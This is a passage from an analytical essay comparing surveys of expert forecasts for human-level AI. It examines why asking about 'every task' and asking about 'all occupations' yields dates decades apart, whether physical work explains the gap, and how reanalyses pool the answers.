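The method of combining answers matters less. Hadshar gives 2061 as the 2016 survey's median year, while Zhang and colleagues calculate 2058 from the same data.

### Who answers the question

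In early 2017 Walsh gave the definition from the 2012–13 survey to three groups. Their median years were:

| Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 548 non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts' date for a 50% chance was 22 years earlier than the AI experts' and 26 years earlier than the robotics experts'. The non-experts don't represent the general public, because they had clicked through from an online article about a poker program beating some of the world's best players, and 85% had a degree. The experts' dates after 2100 are also less reliable than they look, because the only options past that year were "after 2100" and "never".

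The four-year difference between the AI and robotics experts is more relevant to physical work. The robotics experts didn't give much later dates than the AI experts did for a definition that includes physical professions, even though they know from experience how hard it is to make a machine handle objects. They are unlikely to have forgotten those professions, since Walsh had first asked everyone to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. This is only weak evidence that including physical work made little difference, because nobody made a forecast for a definition without it.

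Müller and Bostrom found that the roughly 35% of their respondents who picked "embodied systems" as one of the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI didn't give later dates than the rest. But like the 2009 survey's question about embodiment, this question was about how to build the AI rather than what it must be able to do.

Experts also differ. Walsh suspected that the 2012–13 survey gave early dates because 72 of its 170 respondents came from AGI conferences. That group's median year was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 29 most-cited authors who replied. The sample's composition therefore explains some of the gap between that survey's overall median of 2040 and the 2017 AI experts' median of 2061. But even the most-cited authors' median was 11 years earlier than the 2017 experts'.

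The split was bigger in the 2018 survey, which covered three conferences, one of them devoted to human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated how much that conference's attendees differed from the others after adjusting for job, region and gender. Their coefficients imply that these attendees expected to wait about half as long as the others under definitions that require AI to do at least 90% of tasks. For 50% of tasks, their expected wait was about a third shorter, and the evidence for any difference was weaker. People who disagree about human-level AI may agree much more about the nearer stages of automation.

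### Defining AI by its effect on the economy

Some definitions avoid tasks and occupations altogether and describe what AI does to the economy. "Transformative AI" usually means AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, allows a comparison between this kind of definition and others. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other risks. They forecast for four months in teams, with incentives for accuracy, and many then answered a follow-up survey on their own. Hadshar reports these medians:

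| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and programming problems | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050 | 46% by 2050 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI: world output in one year is more than 15% above any earlier year | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

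The tests in the top row all take place on a computer, while replacing human labor includes physical labor. Superforecasters gave AI a 50% chance of passing the tests by 2060 but only a 13% chance of replacing human labor by 2070. Physical work could explain part of the gap, but so could the requirements that the AI be cheap and able to do every other kind of job. The respondents weren't all the same either, since at most 34 superforecasters answered the question about the tests and 78 answered the follow-up.

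The name "AGI" didn't determine the answers. Superforecasters thought Bostrom declaring AGI by 2050 was more likely than cheap AI replacing human labor by 2070, so they must have expected him to count something less than that as AGI.

The growth threshold is very demanding. World output normally grows by a few percent a year, and at 15% it would double in about five years. The definition compares each year with the highest earlier one, so a rebound after a recession doesn't count. It doesn't explicitly require physical work, but output includes houses, food and nursing care, so physical work affects the forecast anyway. Meeting the threshold also depends on adoption, because an AI able to do every job would fail the test if companies were slow to use it or governments restricted it.

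Replacing "AGI" with this growth threshold lowered the superforecasters' median probability by 2070 from 13% to 3.8%. The AI experts' median fell less, from 20% to 15%. The follow-up survey also asked about the same growth threshold by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. The AI experts' median was 5%, which is inconsistent with their 15% for 2070, because the event can't be less likely by the later date. Removing the label changed their answers more than replacing "AGI" with the growth threshold had.

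The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares some of the tournament's short-term predictions with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. The institute found no relationship between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so these errors don't show which group's dates for AGI are better, but they are a good reason not to use 2060 as a current forecast.

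### Which effects are largest

The table lists the differences in order of size, using the year in which each forecast reaches 50%. It includes the effect of asking for years rather than probabilities, from the 2023 round of ESPAI.

| Change | Difference in median year | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 99% of tasks | 40 years | Same people, questions in rising order |
| From non-experts to AI or robotics experts | 22 to 26 years | Same question, self-selected groups |
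| From 90% to 99% of tasks | 18 to 25 years | Same people, questions in rising order |
| From a typical human to far above every human | About 19 years | Same people, estimated from two probabilities |
| From naming years to naming probabilities | 17 years | Random assignment |
| From third-grade exams to Nobel-level research | 15 years | Same 21 people |
| From separate systems to one system | 0 to 8 years | Same people |

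Coverage has the largest effect in the table, but its 40 years come from comparing a very easy definition with a very hard one. The choice between 90% and 99% of tasks is closer to what survey designers actually face, and its effect is about as large as that of asking different people. The order of the middle rows could easily change with another sample. The effect of naming years or probabilities is the most secure number in the table because it is the only one that comes from random assignment.

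This ranking excludes the economic definition because the median superforecaster gave it far less than a 50% chance of being met by 2070. It also excludes the change of wording in the 2019 survey because the comparisons range from 2 years in one direction to 16 in the other.

Physical work may account for some of the coverage effect. If 40% of all tasks are physical and an AI can already do all the others, raising its coverage from 90% to 99% means going from three quarters of the physical tasks to almost all of them. The 2018 respondents may have added 25 years because they were thinking of plumbing and nursing, or of the hardest few percent of legal and scientific work, but they weren't asked which.

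## Asking about all tasks and asking about all occupations

When two surveys define human-level AI differently, they usually also question different people in different years, so it is hard to tell how much the wording affects their dates. ESPAI largely avoids this problem because AI Impacts assigns its questions about tasks and occupations at random. It has done this in four rounds, and the first three produced about 3,500 forecasts.

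### Why HLMI seems to imply FAOL

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, working without human help, can do every task at a higher standard and a lower cost than the people who do it now. The goal for occupations, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". As Grace and colleagues print them, both definitions require machines to work unaided, and to do so better and more cheaply than human workers. Both also come with the same instructions to respondents, and neither mentions physical work.

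HLMI implies FAOL unless some occupation contains something that isn't a task. Surgery, for example, could be seen as one large task, which "every task" covers directly. It could also be seen as a collection of smaller tasks, such as reading scans, closing wounds and fitting the pieces of the job together. Machines that meet the HLMI definition can do each of these better and more cheaply than human workers, so they can do the whole collection better and more cheaply too. The same reasoning works for any other occupation. The FAOL definition also refers to an occupation as a task, since it requires machines that could "carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

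The reverse implication is weaker, because some tasks belong to no occupation, and machines could take over every job without being able to do those tasks. FAOL is therefore, if anything, the easier definition to meet, so its median year should be the same as HLMI's or earlier.

Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 gap as a framing effect, but they quote the wrong definition of HLMI. They use Müller and Bostrom's, which is easier to meet and covers only most professions. Under that definition the gap isn't puzzling, because AI could plausibly reach that level decades before it could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

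### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 AI Impacts expanded the list to six. The 2023 respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the expansion probably didn't affect the results much. Response rates have fallen from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

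Each respondent is randomly assigned to forecast either HLMI or FAOL, and to name either years or probabilities throughout the survey.

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three points gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The fitted values of *k* and θ minimize the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

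Because Grace and colleagues then average the individual curves, people who expect the event very late strongly influence the published median year. If 30% of respondents give almost no chance of FAOL by a certain year, the other 70% must give it an average chance of 71% for the group average to reach 50%. Some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100 million years. The exact number doesn't matter, because a curve that rises so late is effectively zero in any year of interest.

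The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups therefore measures the effect of the whole set of questions and can't show how much of that effect comes from replacing "task" with "occupation".

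### Four rounds of results

The table gives the median years from every round. The last column shows the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

| Round | Forecasts of HLMI and FAOL | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 and 97 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 461 and 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 1,714 and 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
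| 2024 | 1,580 respondents to the whole survey | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2016 dates come from the waits of 45 and 122 years in the text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Its abstract rounds the 122 years to 120, which would put FAOL in 2136. The 2016 counts include some answers that later data cleaning would have removed. For 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave a wait of 37 years for HLMI, or 2059. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved the date to 2060.

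The 2024 dates are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which describes HLMI in the same terms as the earlier rounds. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026, so 2042 may not reflect what researchers think now. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits.

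FAOL has come decades after HLMI in every round, so the gap is not an accident of one sample, but its size is less certain. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI date moved by only one year and then 13. The 104-year gap in 2022 rests on only 202 FAOL forecasts. Grace and colleagues tested the 48-year drop among the respondents who named years and found it statistically significant (*p* = 0.0052).

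Over the last three rounds, the gap between the answers to the two questions fell from 104 years to 56 because respondents now expect both events sooner. There's no sign that they increasingly treat the two as the same event. In 2016 the group expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, and by 2024 it expected to wait 4.1 times as long.

The gap also appears among people from different parts of the world. The 2016 survey grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates:

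| Region of undergraduate study | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 years | 104 years | 74 years |
| North America | 74 years | 169 years | 95 years |

Respondents from Asia expected both events much sooner than North Americans did, but even their forecast of FAOL was 30 years later than the North Americans' forecast of HLMI. The wording of the question made a bigger difference than the respondents' region, though the paper calls the regional difference striking.

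### The gap at other probabilities

The usual figure for the gap is the difference between the years in which the two curves reach 50%. At other probabilities, the gap between the 2023 curves is very different. Grace and colleagues report the years for 10% and 50%, and Adamczewski recalculated those for 20% and 80% with the original method.

| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
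| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116, so a difference of a few years in this table means little.)

For someone preparing for an early arrival of human-level AI, who cares about the date when its probability reaches 10%, the choice of question shifts that date by only ten years. It shifts the 80% date by seven centuries. Very few respondents can have had 2843, the 80% date for FAOL, in mind, and it is so late because of the averaging. Adamczewski found that most of the individual FAOL curves are close to 100% by 2500, but a large minority are still low enough to hold down the average.

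### The answers before any curve-fitting

With a date like 2843 in the results, it is reasonable to ask whether the method of analysis created the gap. It didn't, because the gap is already there in what people typed. These are the middle answers from 2023, from Adamczewski's tables:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
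| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Among people who named years, the median respondent put even odds of FAOL 50 years later than even odds of HLMI. Only about 15% of those who forecast FAOL put even odds as early as the median date for HLMI.

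Among people who named probabilities, the middle respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years. The extra ten years should have made FAOL more probable, so this comparison understates the difference. (The longest periods differ because of a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts has kept so that its results stay comparable.)

In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect than asking respondents for probabilities instead of years. The first change nearly quadrupled the group's predicted wait, while the second doubled the predicted wait for HLMI, from 17 years to 34. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* implies that in 2016, asking for years instead of probabilities shortened the predicted wait for HLMI by about 29%, after adjusting for respondents' region, seniority and other characteristics.

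The two effects can also add up. A researcher who asked for years and used the HLMI wording would report that the typical expert sees a 50% chance within 20 years. One who asked for probabilities and used the FAOL wording would report that the typical expert sees a 10% chance within 50 years. A reader could easily think the two groups of experts disagreed deeply, when they differ only in which questions they were asked.

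### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski's reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about one event. He pools the answers to both questions and, because fewer people forecast FAOL, resamples the FAOL answers until the two questions have equal weight. The resulting curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

The 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar 2047 for HLMI, but pooling isn't the only thing he changed. He also replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves, and he took the median of the individual probabilities in each year instead of their average. Most of the separate contributions can be estimated from the published points. If the only change were to pool the questions with equal weight, the new curve would lie exactly halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves in every year. Drawing straight lines between the points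 on those curves gives the middle column:

| Probability | Original HLMI curve | Pooling alone (estimated) | Full reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | About 2037 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | About 2079 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | Long after 2110 | 2103 |

Pooling explains essentially all of the change at 50%. The estimate of 2079 is probably a few years too late because it uses straight lines where the real curves bend, and correcting for this would bring it even closer to 2073. Adamczewski also notes that his method gives nearly the same median years as the original method when he keeps the two questions separate.

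At 20%, pooling accounts for about six of the 17 years, and most of the rest comes from using the median. At 80%, pooling makes the date later and using the median makes it earlier. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at about 50%, so their average is 65% and wouldn't reach 80% until much later. Using the median brings the date back to 2103 because the median doesn't depend on how far the lowest answers are below the middle.

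The flexible curves make very little difference at any of these points, even though some of the original fits were poor. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and he chose it partly for convenience. One alternative, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme predictions, so it separates a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance much more sharply than the average does. He couldn't use it here because many individual curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value decides the result for the whole group. The pooled 50% date is therefore more trustworthy than the 20% and 80% dates, which depend heavily on the pooling method.

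### Whether to combine them

The best argument for pooling is that people will quote a single number whatever AI Impacts does, and that number is now nearly always the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

He didn't count press reports, but they seem to show the same preference. The headline in VentureBeat, a technology news site, gave a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years. Portfolio covers the 2024 round more fully and includes the 2098 date for FAOL, but it too leads with HLMI and gives dates from all four rounds only for that question. A reader who follows the survey through the news could easily believe that AI researchers expect machines to take over all human work in the 2040s, though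 half of the evidence on that question points to around 2100.

Adamczewski also argues that AI Impacts already combines answers that differ, since it publishes one date for people who name years and people who name probabilities. He says that if large framing effects were a reason to keep answers apart, AI Impacts should publish those two groups' answers separately too.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because people who name years and people who name probabilities have read the same definition and are clearly forecasting the same event, while people asked about HLMI and FAOL may not be. If respondents picture two different events, the pooled curve isn't a forecast of either one. The pooled date of 2073 is 26 years after the date for every task and 43 years before the date for every occupation, and it doesn't correspond to any definition that respondents saw.

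Adamczewski also chose to weight the two wordings equally. Weighting every respondent equally instead would give HLMI more than two thirds of the total weight and, by the same straight-line estimate, make the 50% date about a decade earlier. Equal weights for the wordings are sensible if neither is better than the other, but the data can't show whether that is true.

If HLMI implies FAOL, pooling the two sets of answers hides their inconsistency without showing which set is mistaken. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling, and acknowledges that a purist might say expert opinion on the question is undefined or unstable. He thinks the separate results should remain available alongside the pooled one.

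The pooled range of 2048 to 2103 is a better one-line summary of what AI researchers expect than HLMI's median year alone, because it doesn't depend on which question the writer prefers, but it is useless for comparing definitions. AI Impacts still gave separate dates for HLMI and FAOL in the 2024 round, so readers can ask what respondents were picturing when they read "every task" and "all occupations".

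## Does physical work explain the gap between tasks and occupations?

In the 2024 preprint on their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "all occupations" but not when they read "every task". If this fully explained the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, AI researchers would expect machines to need those 69 extra years for physical work. Other answers in the same survey make that hard to believe, though physical work could still explain part of the gap.

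The evidence behind the suggestion is informal. Grace and colleagues write only that it seems possible from their experience with question testing. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the testing for that round used spoken interviews with computer science graduate students and others to refine the new questions, which did not include the HLMI and FAOL questions because those date from 2016. In the journal version of October 2025, Grace and colleagues no longer mention physical work when they discuss the gap. They don't say why, so they may have come to doubt the idea or just shortened the discussion.

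The preprint also contains three alternative explanations for the gap. First, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Second, the FAOL question follows questions about particular occupations. Third, respondents may have misread the FAOL question as asking about adoption.

People may also think of the hardest job when they read "all occupations" but not think of the hardest task when they read "every task." Several of these explanations could be true at once.

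### Which jobs people expect to last longest

If physical work is what pushes FAOL into the next century, many respondents should have named plumbers or roofers when AI Impacts asked which occupation machines would be among the last to take over. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O*NET's job families and report the five largest groups:

| Job family | Answers | Physical work involved |
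|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 | Almost none |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 | Some, such as laboratory work |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 | A lot in surgery and nursing |
| Management | 49 | Almost none |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 | Little for writers, a lot for dancers |

Construction and repair work have their own job families, and neither made the top five. Of the 312 answers in the table, 140 are in the two families with almost no physical work. These answers matter for FAOL because its date depends on when the last occupation becomes automatable. If someone expects mathematicians to be last, physical work doesn't explain why they give FAOL a late date.

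But these figures leave out the total number of answers. O*NET has more than 20 job families, and about ten consist mostly of hands-on work. Each of those could have received up to 39 answers without reaching the top five, so hands-on jobs could together have received more answers than computer and mathematical jobs. Some answers in the science and healthcare groups may also refer to physical work, such as a chemist's lab work or a surgeon's operations.

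Very late forecasts strongly influence the averaged curve. Even if most respondents named desk jobs, a minority who named manual jobs and expected them to last for centuries could therefore account for much of the 69-year gap.

The respondents' own profession may also have affected their answers. They were AI researchers, and AI Impacts had just asked them when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. That question would naturally bring computer jobs to mind. People may also overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

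AI Impacts has released anonymized responses to the survey. If these responses include the written answers, anyone could compare the FAOL dates of people who named manual jobs with those of people who named desk jobs. The physical explanation would be much more plausible if the first group's dates were decades later.

### Wiring a house and proving a theorem

Each respondent also forecast four tasks from a list of 39. The list includes four tasks that require a robot: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a 5-kilometer race on two legs and wiring a new home. Respondents gave the first three, and most of the computer tasks, at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected only six tasks to take longer: wiring a home and five intellectual tasks.

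The next table lists those six tasks with the occupations and the two general goals. Grace and colleagues don't print dates for the occupations, but their chart orders every item by the year it reaches 50%, so the printed dates on either side of an occupation give limits for its date.

| Milestone | Wait from 2023 for a 50% chance | Mainly physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | At most about 12 years | No, but partly |
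| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 years | No |
| Truck driver | About 12 years | Yes, though with little manipulation |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years | No |
| Wire a new home | 17 years | Yes |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 years | No |
| Prove publishable theorems | 22 years | No |
| HLMI | 24 years | |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 27 years | No |
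| Surgeon | At least 27 years | Yes |
| AI researcher | Later than surgeon | No |
| FAOL | 93 years | |

Respondents expected robots to be able to wire houses in 2040, five years before AI could prove publishable theorems and seven years before HLMI. This weakens the physical explanation. Someone who dated HLMI to 2047 while thinking only of computer work might then remember that "every task" includes wiring houses. But if they expected robots to do that by 2040, they would have little reason to change their date, and no reason to move it to 2116. For physical work to explain the delay, it would have to be some other kind, far harder than wiring a new home.

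Some of the physical work in an occupation may well be harder than the tasks in the survey. An electrician, for example, has to be able to find a fault in an old house while a family lives in it, which is harder than wiring a new one. The two questions also set different standards, because only the question about occupations limits the cost. A robot that wires a house for a million dollars would count as doing the task, but it would not threaten electricians' jobs. If respondents expect robots to stay expensive for a long time, their dates for physical occupations could be much later than their dates for physical tasks suggest.

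AI research gives better evidence against the physical explanation, because it is mostly done at a computer. Respondents thought AI would be able to research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference by 2042. They put the automation of the whole occupation after 2050, and later than surgery. (The question about AI researchers was also the one that respondents skipped most often, although 90% of those who saw it in the version that asks for years still answered.)

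Some delay is reasonable, since an AI researcher has to do more than write acceptable papers. But HLMI should already include every task in AI research, and respondents still put the occupation later than HLMI. Asking about an occupation therefore produced a later date even though the job involves almost no physical work. The published figures don't make clear how much later, so they can't show whether this effect accounts for most of the 69 years or only a small part.

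The other occupations don't follow the order the physical explanation suggests either. Truck drivers and retail salespeople both work outside an office and have the earliest dates of the four. Driving involves little handling of objects, which may explain its early date, and selling is largely conversation. The surgeon's late date fits the physical explanation, although respondents may also have been thinking of the judgment surgery requires.

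### What changed after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey in the summer, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and the next one in October 2023. Language models improved greatly in between. If respondents expected FAOL to come late because of physical work, their forecasts for it should have moved much less than their forecasts for intellectual work, unless they expected better language models to speed up robotics.

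Grace and colleagues tested the changes among respondents who named years, using a method that discards the most extreme answers before comparing averages. These are the shifts in the wait for a 50% chance:

| Forecast | Years earlier in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13 to 62 |
| Last occupation | 31.7 | 5 to 59 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 9 to 35 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 8 to 17 |
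| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0 to 12 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1 to 6 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −3 to 2 |

The forecast date for FAOL moved most like the dates for the last occupation and AI research, and least like the date for truck driving. This is partly because a later date has more room to move. In the survey's combined forecasts, the waits for FAOL and HLMI both fell by a little over a third, though FAOL's fell by far more years. But that doesn't explain the small change for surgery, because respondents put surgery later than HLMI and moved its date only about half as far.

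The pattern suggests that expectations about difficult intellectual jobs strongly influenced the FAOL date. This evidence is weak because the intervals are wide, and the survey had no forecasts for electricians, plumbers or nurses that could have shown whether the dates for those jobs stayed the same.

### Disruption to science

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption, so people who expect a war or another disaster to interrupt research could give FAOL a later date than HLMI without contradicting themselves.

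Respondents would have to be very pessimistic for disruption to explain the gap. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, when the FAOL curve is still below 20%. If the two events were otherwise the same, disruption would have to prevent more than 60% of the arrivals that respondents expected by then. For comparison, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the mean was 16%. Those figures cover only one kind of disaster, but they don't suggest that most respondents expected science to collapse by the 2040s.

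The forecasts for single tasks are a better check because those questions also lacked the instruction. Respondents still gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2045 and of solving a long-unsolved problem by 2050. If they had expected enough disruption to delay FAOL by decades, their dates for these tasks should have been much later too. The instruction may have made some difference, but probably not much.

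### Adoption

Someone who takes "full automation of labor" (FAOL) to mean that machines have replaced all workers will allow time in their forecast for companies to buy the machines, governments to permit them and customers to accept them. The name encourages this reading because it sounds like a change in the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine.

The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" is also easier to miss in the FAOL version, where it appears in the definition of an automatable occupation, before the questions about particular jobs. In the HLMI version, it is in the same short passage as the goal. The final FAOL definition does refer to machines that "could be built", but a respondent reading quickly could overlook that.

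Respondents don't seem to have made this mistake about every occupation. They gave truck driving even odds of automation by about 2035, which is very early if automation means that machines have replaced nearly all drivers. For the mistake to explain the gap, respondents would have to have misread only the last question in the series.

The 69-year gap also seems too large for adoption delays alone to explain. Full adoption in every occupation would take longer, perhaps much longer, than the under ten years Scott Alexander estimates for half of knowledge-work jobs. Adoption could plausibly add a decade or two to some respondents' dates, but few people would expect employers to keep paying humans for 69 years after machines could do the same work better and for less.

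### The hardest job

The probability that machines can do every job in a set can't be higher than the probability for the hardest one, and it is usually lower. Suppose ten difficult occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2080. If the chances are independent, the probability for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the same breakthroughs would automate all of them, it could be as high as 90%. People who imagine a typical job will therefore give too early a date for "all occupations".

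Respondents who forecast FAOL had help avoiding this mistake, because they had just named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when machines could do it. The HLMI question had no such step. This difference could produce a large gap between the forecasts even if everyone included physical work in both definitions.

The published dates fit this explanation fairly well. A machine that can do every task should be able to do the hardest one, yet the forecast date for HLMI is three years earlier than the date for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem. A respondent could defend that order, because no mathematician can solve such a problem on request, and machines might outdo human workers without being able to solve it. Putting HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers is harder to defend, since people do those jobs every day. Respondents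 who forecast HLMI were probably thinking of typical tasks, or of the kinds of problems AI researchers work on.

The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own research area had covered since they entered it. Extending that rate of progress linearly gives a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues caution that human-level performance in most research areas wouldn't necessarily mean human-level performance on all tasks. But if "every task" made respondents think of the problems in their own field, they would give about this answer for HLMI.

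This explanation is hard to distinguish from the effect of asking about particular occupations first. To separate the two, AI Impacts would have to ask some people about FAOL without the earlier questions. If those people gave dates close to the ones for HLMI, the earlier questions would explain the gap. If their dates were still decades later, the phrase "all occupations" would be enough to produce it.

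The explanation that respondents forget the hardest tasks also overlaps with the physical explanation, because they may well forget the physical tasks too. Reminding respondents about physical work should close most of the gap if that is what they left out, but should do much less if they also left out the hardest parts of science and management.

### Mathematics and robotics since 2023

Respondents expected robots to wire houses before AI could prove publishable theorems. AI's progress in mathematics since then gives some reason to doubt that order. In April 2024, the AI Index, a yearly report on AI progress, still rated AI below humans at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level there a year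 later.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so these results don't meet either of the survey's harder mathematical milestones. The milestone forecast for 2045 requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself. The one forecast for 2050 requires only a single solution to a long-standing problem, without further human input, so AI could reach it before the 2045 milestone. If an AI company announced such a solution, mathematicians would need to check it and find out how much help the system had.

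The wiring task is just as demanding. The robot gets a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would have. It must then wire a new home without more help, so a video of a robot connecting a socket wouldn't count.

If AI meets the mathematical milestones years before a robot can wire a house, respondents will have been wrong about which is harder. That wouldn't show that they left physical work out of HLMI, because their answers depended on what they believed in 2023. But in future surveys, researchers who have seen AI master mathematics before robots can wire houses might name electricians as the last occupation to be automated, and physical work could then explain more of the gap than it did in 2023.

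### An experiment on the physical clause

AI Impacts could isolate the effect of physical work by randomly assigning equal numbers of respondents to six versions of one question. Three versions would ask about every task and three about all occupations. In each set of three, one version would explicitly include physical work, one would explicitly exclude it, and one would not mention it. All six would have the same instructions about disruption and adoption, and none would come after questions about particular jobs.

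If different assumptions about physical work explained the whole gap, the results would look like this, using the 2023 dates:

| Wording | Physical work not mentioned | Physical work included | Physical work excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2047 | 2116 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2116 | 2116 | 2047 |

If different assumptions about physical work explained the whole gap between tasks and occupations, the gap would disappear when the questions stated whether physical work counts. If they explained none of it, the gap would stay the same size. If they explained part of it, the gap would shrink by that amount. For example, if the gap was 69 years when the questions didn't say whether physical work counts and 50 years when both said it does, different assumptions would account for about 19 years.

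The gap might shrink even without a physical clause, because the six versions would no longer differ in their instructions or preceding questions. Comparing the new gap with the original one would show how much those differences had contributed to it.

The 2023 survey collected 2,488 forecasts of HLMI and FAOL, which would give about 415 for each version. That is probably enough to detect the effect of a clause that closes most of a 69-year gap, but probably not an effect of ten years, given how widely the answers about occupations vary.

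The existing data could provide a cheaper test. If AI Impacts drew each respondent's four tasks evenly from the list, about a third of respondents forecast at least one task that requires a robot, such as folding laundry. Those who did so before forecasting HLMI had just been reminded of physical work. If people normally leave it out of "every task", this group should give later HLMI dates than respondents who saw only computer tasks. A small difference would be inconclusive, because a question about laundry may not make people think of other physical work, such as nursing.

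## Forecasts with and without a physical requirement

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts and forecasters, about AGI under a definition that covers only non-physical work. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. ESPAI's 2024 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, an earlier date, even though HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and so should be harder to achieve.

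### What LEAP asked

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

This excludes occupations that are mainly physical, such as nursing, and also the physical tasks in the remaining occupations. In the earlier example of chemists and nurses, only the chemists' 70 hours at a desk would count, out of 200 hours of work.

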